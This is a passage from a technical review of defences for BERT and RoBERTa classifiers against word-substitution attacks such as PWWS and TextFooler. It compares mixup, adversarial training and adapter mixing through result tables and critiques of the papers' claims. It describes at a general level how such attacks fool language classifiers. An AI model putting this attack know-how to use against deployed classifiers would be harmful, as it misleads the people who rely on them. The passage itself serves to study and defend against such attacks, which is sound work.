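
λhᵢ + (1 − λ)(hⱼ + d) = [λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ] + (1 − λ)d.

This is the ordinary blend of the two texts plus a smaller copy of the shift, and the label is the same with or without the shift. For example, the vectors (2, 0) for a positive text and (0, 1) for a negative one blend to (1.4, 0.3) at λ = 0.7. If an attack moves the negative text to (1.2, 0.6), the blend moves to (1.76, 0.18), but its label stays 70% positive and 30% negative. Training on such blends teaches the model to ignore shifts like d at many points and at many sizes. Other texts benefit only if attacks shift them in similar directions, and Si and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

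Mixup may also limit the harm from adversarial texts with wrong labels, since it worked well with random labels on CIFAR-10. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler's rules allow such a text, a film review in which "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling". However, AMDA would still train on the wrong label at full strength through its cross-entropy term.

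### Results under attack

Si and colleagues tested the method on SST-2 (1,821 test sentences), IMDB (488 reviews) and AG News (a random tenth of the test set, or 760 items). They used AG News only with RoBERTa. All the results come from targeted evaluation with PWWS and TextFooler. The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent, and the last row is the plain average of the ten rows above it:

| Model and dataset | Attack | Plain | ADA | TMix | SMix | AMDA-TMix | AMDA-SMix |
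|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.83 | 27.18 | 21.20 | 22.52 | 38.82 | 31.52 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 2.97 | 9.01 | 3.51 | 4.61 | 13.23 | 17.35 |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.18 | 25.82 | 43.24 | 31.97 | 51.02 | 60.86 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.64 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 2.66 | 4.51 | 17.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.39 | 25.26 | 30.04 | 31.52 | 36.74 | 41.85 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.44 | 9.67 | 11.04 | 8.29 | 13.78 | 16.80 |
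| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.07 | 24.80 | 44.06 | 41.39 | 50.41 | 55.12 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 6.35 | 12.50 | 21.11 | 22.34 | 51.84 | 49.18 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | PWWS | 47.50 | 66.97 | 45.66 | 45.13 | 69.74 | 70.00 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | TextFooler | 25.53 | 44.61 | 26.58 | 22.63 | 56.32 | 51.32 |
| Average | | 18.5 | 24.9 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 38.6 | 41.1 |

The largest gain is for RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler. After the attack, the plain model classified 31 of the 488 reviews correctly. ADA raised this to 61, TMix to 103 and AMDA-TMix to 253. But AMDA-TMix had classified 474 correctly before the attack, so TextFooler still succeeded on 47% of those.

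BERT gained much less in the same setting. Its after-attack accuracy rose from 1.64% to 4.51% with AMDA-TMix and to 17.42% with AMDA-SMix, or from 8 correctly classified reviews to 22 and 85. AMDA makes these classifiers more robust, but most of them are still easy to fool. On SST-2, no model kept more than 42% accuracy under either attack.

### Where the parts fail alone

Mixup without adversarial texts did not reliably improve robustness. On IMDB, TMix lowered BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 1.64% to 0.00%, but raised it from 24.18% to 43.24% under PWWS. This resembles the results with images, where mixup helped mainly against weak attacks. RoBERTa doesn't fit this pattern, because TMix raised its accuracy on IMDB by about 15 points under both attacks.

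On AG News, RoBERTa correctly classified 14 fewer of 760 items under PWWS with TMix, and 18 fewer with SMix. Under TextFooler, it classified 8 more correctly with TMix and 22 fewer with SMix. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, and they are no evidence that mixing alone protects a news classifier.

ADA reduced RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS from 28.39% to 25.26% on SST-2 and from 28.07% to 24.80% on IMDB, even though the model had trained on examples generated by that attack. On AG News, ADA accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy by about 19 points under each attack.

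The results on IMDB may be weak because there were too few adversarial texts. Attacking long reviews is slow, so when Si and colleagues tested how much adversarial data to add, they attacked between 5% and 20% of the training reviews, compared with 25% to 100% of the SST-2 sentences. But this wouldn't explain why ADA also failed for RoBERTa on SST-2.

### Is the combination more than the sum of its parts?

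Both versions of AMDA outperformed ADA and the matching form of mixup in all ten settings. Si and colleagues conclude that this "proves" the two parts complement each other, which is too strong a claim for one table of results. Still, the pattern is more striking than they point out, because the combined methods gained more than the sum of their parts. ADA's average gain of 6.4 points and TMix's 6.2 add up to 12.6, while AMDA-TMix gained 20.2. The gains from ADA and SMix add up to 11.2, while AMDA-SMix gained 22.7.

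AMDA also gained more than the sum of its two parts in 18 of the 20 individual comparisons. With RoBERTa on SST-2 under PWWS, ADA lost 3.1 points and SMix gained 3.1, but AMDA-SMix gained 13.5.

This is what one would expect if mixup reduced the slope and adversarial texts reduced the distance, but it could also result from how after-attack accuracy is measured. A text counts towards it only if the attack fails on that text. Suppose an attack can lower a text's score by 10 units, and a drop of 4 is enough to change the prediction. Two defences that each cut the attack's effect to 7 units would gain nothing separately, but together they might bring it below 4. Accuracy close to zero can therefore hide real progress from each defence, and all of that progress is then credited to the combination.

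AMDA also had more settings to tune than either part alone. Si and colleagues first chose the share of training texts to attack, then fixed it and chose α. Trying more settings gives more chances of a lucky run. Tuning is unlikely to explain a jump from 61 or 103 reviews to 253, but it could matter for the smaller gains, such as BERT's 22 reviews with AMDA-TMix against 15 with ADA.

### TMix or SMix?

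Without adversarial texts, TMix and SMix each did better in five of the ten settings. Within AMDA, SMix did better in seven and had the higher average, 41.1% against 38.6%. Much of that difference comes from BERT on IMDB, where SMix led by 9.8 points under PWWS and 12.9 under TextFooler. On AG News under PWWS, SMix led by two items.

There is no obvious rule for choosing between TMix and SMix. TMix gave the best result for BERT on SST-2 under PWWS and for RoBERTa on IMDB and AG News under TextFooler, but these settings have no model, attack or text length in common. SMix seems a reasonable first choice, mainly because it avoids the padding problem and didn't collapse in any setting, though trying both is better if there is enough computing time.

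### Clean accuracy

Averaged over the ten settings, ADA lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, AMDA-TMix by 0.2 and AMDA-SMix by 0.4. The largest loss was 1.9 points for ADA and 1.6 for AMDA, both for RoBERTa on SST-2 with TextFooler's adversarial examples. In a few cases AMDA had higher clean accuracy than the plain model. For example, BERT on SST-2 rose from 91.27% to 92.15% with AMDA-SMix and TextFooler's examples.

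AMDA has slightly higher clean accuracy than ADA on average, but AMDA-TMix scored lower than ADA in three of the ten settings and AMDA-SMix in four. The IMDB test set is also so small that a single review changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

The loss of clean accuracy that AMDA is meant to reduce may depend on the attack used in training. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa with A2T, clean accuracy rose in six of eight cases without any mixing. On IMDB, for example, BERT went from 93.97% to 94.49%. A version that lets BERT propose the replacement words lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases. A2T takes its replacements from word vectors built for finding synonyms, while Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. If they are right, choosing better synonyms may protect clean accuracy at least as well as mixing does.

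### Words replaced

In all 16 comparisons on SST-2 and IMDB, the attacks had to replace more words to fool AMDA models than plain ones. On IMDB, PWWS replaced an average of 37.48% of the words when attacking plain RoBERTa and 59.68% when attacking RoBERTa with AMDA-TMix. TextFooler replaced 12.61% and 16.62% for the same two models.

However, a higher modification rate doesn't always come with higher after-attack accuracy. For RoBERTa on IMDB, ADA raised PWWS's modification rate from 37.48% to 49.36%, but after-attack accuracy fell. For BERT on IMDB, PWWS replaced 34.53% of the words against ADA and only 27.79% against AMDA-SMix, yet AMDA-SMix had more than twice the after-attack accuracy. If the modification rate is averaged only over successful attacks, it leaves out the texts that were hardest to attack, which could explain the mismatch.

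With 59.68% of their words replaced, many of the altered reviews have probably lost some meaning. AMDA-TMix's score of 50.41% in that setting could therefore understate its robustness to changes a reader would accept. This doubt applies less strongly to the plain model, because PWWS replaced fewer words when attacking it.

### Training and testing on the same attack

Si and colleagues write that for ADA and AMDA they added the "corresponding" adversarial examples from PWWS and TextFooler to the training set. This most naturally means that they trained a separate model for each attack, and the clean accuracies support that reading. The plain, TMix and SMix models have the same clean accuracy listed for both attacks, because a single model was tested against both, while the two figures usually differ for ADA and AMDA. On this reading, each ADA or AMDA model was tested against the attack that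 generated its adversarial training examples. The paper reports no tests of these models against the other attack.

The comparison with ADA is fair because ADA and AMDA both used examples of the attack. The comparison with TMix and SMix favours AMDA, since models trained with mixup alone were trained without adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi call it "hardly surprising" that training on an attack helps against that attack, and they recommend testing on other attacks.

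Their own results show how much can carry over. They trained BERT on A2T's texts and then tried four other attacks as well. BAE uses BERT to propose words, while PSO takes its replacements from HowNet, another lexical database. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, for ordinary BERT and then for BERT trained with A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | Single-sentence film reviews (MR) |
|---|---|---|
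| A2T (the training attack) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% |

On IMDB, the protection against unfamiliar attacks was substantial, though usually weaker than against A2T. On the short reviews, little of the protection extended to unfamiliar attacks other than PSO. TextFooler's success rate fell by only one point, even though it uses the same kind of word vectors as A2T.

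Ivgi and Berant found that the transfer also depends on the task. They fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDB with adversarial texts generated once with TextFooler, much as ADA does. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 70.2% to 77.5%. It rose by only 2.6 points under each of two other search methods, and fell from 73.1% to 67.7% under an attack that tries synonyms at random. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the same training raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 7 to 11 points under all four attacks.

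AMDA's gains may therefore shrink against an unfamiliar attack, probably more so on short texts. Mixup alone gives a rough idea of the protection that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. For RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler, TMix alone scored 21.11%, well above 6.35% but far below 51.84%. AMDA trained on PWWS and tested on TextFooler might score between 21.11% and 51.84%, or outside that range.

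### How many adversarial texts to add

Increasing the share of attacked texts in AMDA-SMix didn't consistently raise after-attack accuracy. Si and colleagues tested four shares on SST-2 and four smaller ones on IMDB.

Yoo and Qi obtained a similar result without mixup. They trained BERT on IMDB with adversarial texts equal to 0% to 100% of the training set. The model with 20% was the most robust, though the exact share made little difference. The method therefore doesn't need many adversarial texts, but this result counts against the simple form of the coverage argument. If ADA's only problem were too few adversarial texts, five times as many should help at least somewhat.

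### Attacking once or attacking again

AMDA attacks the victim model once, before training the new model. The alternative is to attack the model being trained and replace the adversarial texts as it changes. This seems better in principle, since texts made by attacking the victim target the weaknesses of a different model.

Si and colleagues tried generating new adversarial texts at each epoch (one pass through the training data) for RoBERTa on SST-2. AMDA-SMix's accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 41.85% to 28.78%, compared with 28.39% for plain RoBERTa, so regenerating the texts removed almost the entire benefit.

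Their explanation is that a model is still poorly fine-tuned in its first few epochs, so the texts that fool it then are not very challenging, unlike those that fool a finished model. They didn't test this hypothesis, for example by waiting an epoch or two before the first attack. They also reused the share of adversarial texts and the α from the one-shot method, which may not suit the repeated one.

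Yoo and Qi's procedure does include such a wait. They train for one epoch on clean texts, then for three more epochs, generating new adversarial texts before each. The gains they report fit the hypothesis, but they didn't compare their procedure with a single attack.

Ivgi and Berant did make that comparison, without mixup, and got the opposite result. In their repeated version, half of every batch consists of adversarial texts that target the model in its current state, right from the start of training. BFF is their own attack, which can go back to an earlier alteration when a promising one leads nowhere. The figures are averages of three runs and give the percentage of texts on which both TextFooler and BFF failed:

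| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56× |
| TextFooler, at every step | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58× |
| BFF, once | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60× |
| BFF, at every step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271× |
| Eight random synonym versions per text | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8× |

Training with repeated attacks did better on all three datasets, by 18 to 25 points on IMDB. If texts from a half-trained model were useless, this training should have suffered at least as much as Si and colleagues' version. So the hypothesis can't be the full explanation, though it may be part of it.

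The dataset could account for some of the disagreement. Si and colleagues tested only SST-2, where Ivgi and Berant found a difference of less than one point. Ivgi and Berant allow only synonyms that pass strict checks on grammar and meaning, which leaves an average SST-2 sentence with about 28 possible versions and an IMDB review with about 2 × 10⁶⁴. A second attack has little to find among 28 versions. The strict checks also explain why Ivgi and Berant report much higher accuracies than Si and colleagues. But a small search space can explain only why repeating the attack didn't help much, not why it made AMDA 13 points worse.

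*SemRoDe* (2024) trains a model to give original and adversarial texts similar representations. In a comparison on MR with BERT, adversarial texts generated once were sufficient, and new ones at every epoch did not seem necessary. But the method generates these texts during the first epoch, when the model has barely begun fine-tuning, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only a finished model yields useful adversarial texts.

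The single attack is the sensible choice for AMDA as it stands, because it is the version that worked. Repeated attacks after a clean first epoch are worth testing properly on long texts, with the share of adversarial texts and α tuned for them.

Mixup should also be tested with random synonym substitutions in place of an attack. On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant got better robustness from adding eight random synonym versions of each review than from a single round of either attack, in about a seventh of the training time. Si and colleagues combined mixup only with texts from an attack, so their experiments don't show whether random synonyms would have worked as well in AMDA.

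## Can mixing be done better than with random pairs and random weights?

AMDA draws both the partner and the mixing weight at random. Other researchers have tried choosing one or the other deliberately. Most wanted higher accuracy or more reliable confidence scores, and only one of the methods below was tested against word-substitution attacks.

### Searching for the weight that changes the answer

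Counterfactual Adversarial Training (CAT) addresses accidental patterns in the training data. If an actor's name appears mostly in positive reviews, a classifier may learn to treat the name as praise. One remedy is to train on counterfactual examples, which differ from a real example as little as possible but have a different label. People usually have to write these by hand, so Wang and colleagues look for them among hidden representations instead.

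They mix a text's representation h with that of a random partner, h′:

h̃ = (1 − a)h + ah′.

The partner's share, a, starts at a random value. A few gradient steps then adjust it to maximise

−|a| + γ · loss(f(h̃), y) + η · max f(h̃),

where f is the part of the network above the mixing layer and y is the text's own label. The first term keeps the blend close to the text. The second is large when the model no longer assigns the blend to class y. The third is the highest class probability, so it favours a confident prediction for any class.

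Wang and colleagues set γ to 10 and η to 20, and with these values the search can move the wrong way. With two classes and a probability of p for the original label, the last two terms add up to 19.1 at p = 0.9, 16.9 at p = 0.5 and 41.0 at p = 0.1. If the model still favours the original label at the starting value, the search climbs back towards the original text, and the penalty on a pushes it the same way. The search ends on the other side of the boundary only if its random start was already there. This may be why most blends in their plots lie close to the original texts late in training. Wang and colleagues take this closeness as a sign that the loss has become smoother.

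The blend never gets a label of its own. It only determines how much the original text counts in the loss:

weight = max f(h) / max f(h̃).

If the model assigns 95% confidence to its prediction for a text and 50% to its prediction for the text's blend, the text gets a weight of 1.9 in the loss. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, training alternates between this weighted loss and the ordinary one.

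Wang and colleagues derive the weight from importance sampling, a way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. The derivation divides two probabilities of the same label, but the weight divides the highest probability for the text by the highest for its blend, and these can belong to different classes. If a text is 95% positive and its blend 90% negative, the ratio for the positive label is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, while the weight is 0.95/0.90 = 1.06. The approximation is therefore poor for the blends that the search is meant to find.

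CAT improved accuracy all the same. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 45 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and training set size. The gains were largest on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. These are accuracies with 50 and with 1,000 labelled pairs per class:

| Model | Ordinary | CAT without the search | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.6% / 77.2% | 59.4% / 77.9% | 60.3% / 78.2% |
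| RoBERTa-base | 59.9% / 83.1% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 64.5% / 83.8% |
| BERT-large | 60.1% / 81.0% | 62.8% / 81.2% | 64.8% / 81.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 62.7% / 86.0% | 61.9% / 85.6% | 65.1% / 86.1% |

The middle column uses random values of a and keeps the reweighting. For BERT-base, the search added an average of 0.9 points across the twelve settings. The results for the large models are less certain because Wang and colleagues removed outlier runs before averaging.

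They also applied CAT to SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages in Wikipedia articles. They mixed only the parts of the article outside the answer, which worked better than mixing the whole input. CAT raised the share of questions that BERT-base answered exactly right from 51.8% to 62.7% with a twentieth of the training data, and from 80.8% to 81.8% with all of it. But the version without the adversarial search for the weight reached 63.9% on the small sample, so that search can't explain the largest gain in the paper. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, BERT-base gained 5.1 points with a twentieth of the data and 1.6 with all of it, while BERT-large lost 2.0 points with a fifth of the data.

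None of these tests involved an attack on the trained model. People wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to be misleading, but the questions are the same for every model. The closest thing to a robustness test used SNLI pairs containing the phrase "on a bench". Of the 100 training pairs, 80 were labeled "contradiction", compared with 20 of the 100 test pairs. CAT raised BERT-base's test accuracy from 35% to 48%. This suggests that the model relied less on the phrase, though the test covered only one phrase and the gain was about 13 correct answers.

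### Shifting the weight but not the label

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mixing Policy for Relaxing Locally Linear Constraints in Mixup*, argue that mixup's demand for straight-line predictions between examples is too strict and causes underfitting. Their method, AMP, makes an ordinary blend and soft label with a random λ, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

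λ′ = λ + ε · ∂loss/∂λ.

It blends the pair again with weight λ′ but keeps the label's weight at λ, then trains on whichever of the two blends has the higher loss.

Suppose the vectors (2, 0) from a positive text and (0, 1) from a negative text are blended at λ = 0.7, giving (1.4, 0.3). The label is 70% positive, but the model gives the positive class only 60%, so moving the blend towards the negative text raises the loss. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.002 and limit the gradient to 1, so the adjusted weight λ′ can't fall below 0.698. At that weight, the blend is (1.396, 0.302), and its label is still 70% positive.

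This is a tiny change, yet the reported effects are sometimes large. On TREC, the set of questions sorted by type, AMP reduced the error of a convolutional network from 6.7% to 4.6% compared with ordinary mixing at the last hidden layer. Liu and colleagues note that they tuned AMP on this network, which may have enlarged the gain. For BERT-base the differences are much smaller. These are mean error rates over ten random seeds:

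| Dataset | No mixing | Last-layer mixup | Last-layer AMP | Embedding mixup | Embedding AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| SST-1 (five grades of sentiment) | 47.3% | 44.5% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| SST-2 | 6.9% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| MR | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

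AMP did better in all ten comparisons, but mostly by 0.1 to 0.3 points. TREC has 500 test questions, so 0.1 points is half a question. The improvement was larger when labels were scarce. With 160 labelled TREC questions, the error fell from 51.0% to 42.1%, and with 215 it fell from 29.8% to 25.6%. Differences this large over ten runs are hard to attribute to chance, even though the standard deviations were about 7 and 4 points.

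It's hard to see how moving a blend by at most 0.2% of the distance between two texts could do this. A control with random shifts of the same size would show whether the adversarial direction matters. Liu and colleagues report no such control and no test under attack.

A better weight also can't fix a limitation of random pairs. CAT and AMP search only along the line from a text to a random partner. That line may not lead towards the text's synonym variants, and choosing a different partner would change its direction.

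### Mixing a sentence with its own altered version

The most direct choice of partner for a text is its own adversarial version. Reich, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation For Improving Generalization in Named Entity Recognition*, where the model's task is labelling the names in a sentence by type, such as person, organisation or location.

Unlike synonym swaps, these alterations change the correct label. For example, one rule changes "graduate in Brazil" to "graduate from Brazil University", which makes "Brazil" part of an organisation's name. A model that has memorised "Brazil" as a location will fail on such sentences. Other rules turn an organisation into a place by deleting a word, or a team into a person by adding a surname.

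Reich and colleagues ran each original sentence and its altered version through BERT-base up to layer 8, 9 or 10, then averaged their vectors and token labels position by position. They made two blends from each pair, one nearer the original and one nearer the altered sentence. The words don't always line up, because an inserted word shifts every later word by one position.

They measured F1, a score that combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The challenge set consists of 1,000 altered test sentences that two graduate students checked by hand. For the out-of-domain test, the models also trained on five examples per class from another collection, OntoNotes. The percentages in the first column are the share of eligible training sentences that the researchers altered:

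| Training | Original test set | Challenge set | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 71.8 | 58.7 |
| Altered sentences, 10% | 90.4 | 86.2 | 61.1 |
| The same with mixing | 90.8 | 88.8 | 67.5 |
| Altered sentences, 30% | 90.8 | 86.4 | 60.8 |
| The same with mixing | 90.9 | 87.3 | 69.5 |
| Altered sentences, 100% | 90.5 | 87.7 | 57.8 |
| The same with mixing | 90.5 | 90.2 | 67.1 |

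On the challenge set, the altered sentences raised the score by 14 to 16 points, and mixing added another 0.5 to 2.6. The gain from mixing was smallest at 50%, which the table leaves out, and there stronger dropout did slightly better than mixing (88.9 against 88.0). The training and test alterations came from the same rules, although Reich and colleagues withheld a quarter of the inserted phrases from training.

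The out-of-domain gains from mixing are larger, at 5 to 9 points, but that test set has only 50 examples. Another kind of alteration, from a toolkit called TextFlint, achieved similar scores there without mixing. It reached 69.1 when all eligible sentences were altered, compared with 67.1 for mixing.

Reich and colleagues also mixed pairs of ordinary training sentences and report that this performed much worse than mixing each sentence with an altered version of itself. They conclude that their pairing is the better design. However, the control contained no altered sentences, so the comparison changed both the training data and the choice of partner. Mixing random pairs from a training set that includes the altered sentences, as AMDA does, would have isolated the effect of the partner.

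For synonym attacks, pairing a text with its own altered version would need no soft labels, because both have the same label. The results on names give some reason to try this, but they don't show whether it would defend against these attacks better than random pairing.

### Choosing pairs by how hard they are to learn

Another approach selects examples by how the model behaves on them during training. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, wanted better calibration, which they measured with expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

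ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90% right, and 400 at 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

The method begins with a trial training run. After each epoch, it records every example's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An example's average margin over all epochs is called its area under the margin. For example, margins of −1, 2 and 5 give an area of 2. The method then splits the training set at the median area into an easy half and a hard half.

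The main training run mixes each example with two partners from the other half, the most similar one and the most dissimilar one. The first blend is meant to resemble ordinary data, and the second to resemble data from elsewhere. All mixing happens at the [CLS] vector. The loss gives 80% of the weight to the real example and 10% to each blend.

Park and Caragea's measure of similarity has little to do with the content of the texts. They compare saliency maps, which hold the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to each class score. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. With three classes, the map therefore depends only on how the model divides its probability among them. With two classes, both entries in the map are always equal, so any two examples have a similarity of exactly 1. One of their three training tasks, deciding whether two Quora questions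 mean the same thing, has two classes, so the most similar and most dissimilar partners must be arbitrary there.

*A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models* (Park and Caragea, 2022) presents a second method from the same year, TDMixUp, which uses the model's probability for the correct label instead of saliency. A trial run records this probability after each epoch. Examples with a high average and little variation count as easy, and those with a lot of variation count as ambiguous. TDMixUp takes the top third of each kind and mixes easy examples with ambiguous ones.

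TDMixUp also tries to remove mislabeled examples from the easy group. It deliberately mislabels some training examples, measures their area under the margin, and uses those measurements to set a threshold. It then discards easy examples whose area falls below the threshold. About 57% of the training data remains.

Park and Caragea tested both methods on three pairs of datasets, training on one and testing on both. Models trained on SNLI also faced MNLI, which covers inference in more varied kinds of writing. The Quora models faced paraphrases from Twitter. For SWAG, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a sentence from four, the second test was HellaSWAG, a harder version. The table gives the ECE of BERT in per cent, averaged over five runs:

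| Training | SNLI | Quora | SWAG | MNLI | Twitter | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 7.09 | 8.51 | 12.62 |
| Mixup on embeddings | 7.73 | 9.04 | 7.08 | 19.51 | 11.70 | 10.93 |
| Manifold Mixup, saliency paper | 3.17 | 8.55 | 5.18 | 12.92 | 12.10 | 9.82 |
| Manifold Mixup, TDMixUp paper | 1.51 | 3.02 | 4.12 | 8.06 | 7.68 | 13.56 |
| Margin and saliency | 1.29 | 2.05 | 2.01 | 2.73 | 5.69 | 5.49 |
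| TDMixUp | 1.22 | 1.53 | 2.16 | 2.91 | 6.08 | 9.45 |

Random mixing on the embeddings made calibration worse on five of the six test sets, which is surprising because mixup is often recommended for improving calibration. It also reduced accuracy, for example from 79.4% to 75.0% on SWAG. The two selective methods improved calibration on all six test sets and either kept accuracy within about half a point of ordinary training or raised it slightly.

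The two rows for Manifold Mixup should be close, but on MNLI one is 12.92% and the other 8.06%. One paper mixed the output of BERT's last layer and the other mixed the output of a task-specific layer on top, which may explain the gap. Either way, seemingly minor choices in the baseline can affect the results as much as the choice of pairs.

### What the choice of pairs contributes

The saliency method chooses pairs differently from ordinary mixup and also takes most of its loss from real examples. An ablation helps to separate the effects of these two differences. When Park and Caragea replaced the split by margin with a random one, the ECE on MNLI rose from 2.26% to 7.74%, close to the 7.09% of ordinary training and far below the 19.51% of embedding mixup. (This ablation also used label smoothing, which softens the hard labels slightly.) So the emphasis on real examples, or mixing at the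 [CLS] vector, probably prevents most of the harm that embedding mixup does to calibration. The split by margin seems to provide the improvement over ordinary training.

For TDMixUp, Park and Caragea compared their pairs with random pairs drawn from the same easy and ambiguous groups. They also ran the method without the filter for wrong labels. These are again ECE values for BERT:

| Pairs | SNLI | Quora | SWAG | MNLI | Twitter | HellaSWAG |
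|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.70 | 3.06 | 4.51 | 6.89 | 6.53 | 15.87 |
| Easy with ambiguous, unfiltered | 2.39 | 1.89 | 4.21 | 5.84 | 6.48 | 10.54 |
| Easy with ambiguous, filtered | 1.22 | 1.53 | 2.16 | 2.91 | 6.08 | 9.45 |

On four of the six test sets, the filter made a bigger difference than the choice of pairs. On SNLI, the chosen pairs did worse than random ones until the filter removed some examples. A researcher with noisy labels might get much of the benefit by filtering the data and leaving the pairs random, though Park and Caragea didn't test that combination.

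Temperature scaling also improves calibration, with less computation. It divides all the class scores of a finished model by one number, fitted on held-out data, and needs no trial run. In the saliency paper, it reduced ordinary BERT's ECE to 1.14%, 0.97% and 0.85% on the three datasets used for training, lower than the saliency method achieved there without scaling. Careful mixing is most useful for calibration when the model will be used on unfamiliar kinds of text. Out of domain, scaling left ordinary BERT at 7.15% on Twitter and 12.83% on HellaSWAG, while the saliency method with scaling reached 3.16% and 4.11%.

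### Why good calibration doesn't stop an attack

Calibration is averaged over unaltered texts, while robustness to attack depends on the worst version of each text that an attacker can find. A classifier that is 90% confident about every review and correct on 90% of them has an ECE of zero, yet replacing one word in each review with a synonym might change every answer. Conversely, a classifier that labels everything positive with full confidence is immune to attack, but on a balanced test set it is right half the time and has an ECE of 50%.

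Temperature scaling can improve calibration without making a model more robust to altered text. It divides all the scores by the same positive number, which changes the confidence but never the order of the classes. On SNLI, it reduced the ECE of embedding mixup from 7.73% to 3.18% without changing any predictions. The model would still misclassify any altered text that it misclassified before scaling.

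Out of domain, the saliency method also changes BERT's confidence more than its accuracy. On HellaSWAG, BERT with the method chose the right continuation 34.6% of the time, compared with 34.5% for ordinary BERT and 25% for random guessing, but it was less confident when wrong. That is useful if a person reviews the uncertain cases. It may also help flag some altered texts, but neither paper tested its models on adversarial examples.

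### Mixing models instead of examples

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, move the averaging from the examples to the model's parameters. They use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a researcher trains while the pretrained model stays fixed. One adapter learns from clean texts and another from adversarial ones. Their method, AdpMixup, combines the two when the model classifies a text:

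θ = θ₀ + βΔ_clean + (1 − β)Δ_adv,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters and each Δ for the change that an adapter makes. At β = 1 the model uses only the clean adapter, and at β = 0 only the adversarial one. In the later form of the method, β differs from text to text. AdpMixup sets it using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is.

Nguyen and Le present this as a counterpart to mixing examples. In their account of AMDA, which overlooks its random pairing, λ moves training smoothly between clean and adversarial data, and β does the same for two models. But averaging parameters is a different operation. If the adapters change the model only a little, its output is roughly linear in those changes, and

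f(θ₀ + βΔ_clean + (1 − β)Δ_adv) ≈ βf(θ₀ + Δ_clean) + (1 − β)f(θ₀ + Δ_adv).

The result is approximately a weighted vote of two models on one real text, with no virtual examples or soft labels. Nguyen and Le use this resemblance to a vote to explain why averaging adapters works better than averaging two fully fine-tuned models.

The practical attraction is that a defender can respond to a new attack by training one more small adapter. The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on clean and on altered texts, averaged over five tasks that include SST-2 and IMDB. The altered texts come from the same attack that supplied the adversarial training data:

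| Training | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 91.7% / 46.8% | 91.7% / 56.1% |
| Adversarial texts only | 54.5% / 69.4% | 55.6% / 78.8% |
| Both together | 90.0% / 64.7% | 89.4% / 70.4% |
| Average of two full models | 84.7% / 59.0% | 82.5% / 63.0% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% / 69.5% | 91.5% / 76.2% |

AdpMixup matches the clean model on clean texts and matches or nearly matches the adversarial model on altered ones. It also did well against word-substitution attacks that supplied no training data. When trained with adversarial texts from one attack, it scored 65.7% on texts from other attacks, compared with 60.4% for training on clean and adversarial texts together. With three known attacks, the scores were 69.1% and 64.0%, and AdpMixup's clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. Choosing β for each text is important, because weighting the adapters equally for every text worked nearly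 as well with one known attack but cut clean accuracy to 76.4% with three.

These figures come from static evaluation, which is suspect here for a particular reason. BERT trained only on TextFooler's texts classified 68.6% of the altered SST-2 sentences correctly but only 23.6% of the clean ones. With PWWS, the figures were 82.6% and 19.3%. Guessing would score about 50% on clean sentences, so these models must have learned, at least in part, to give the opposite of the usual answer. Doing so raises accuracy on texts selected because they fool an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't make a model robust in any useful sense.

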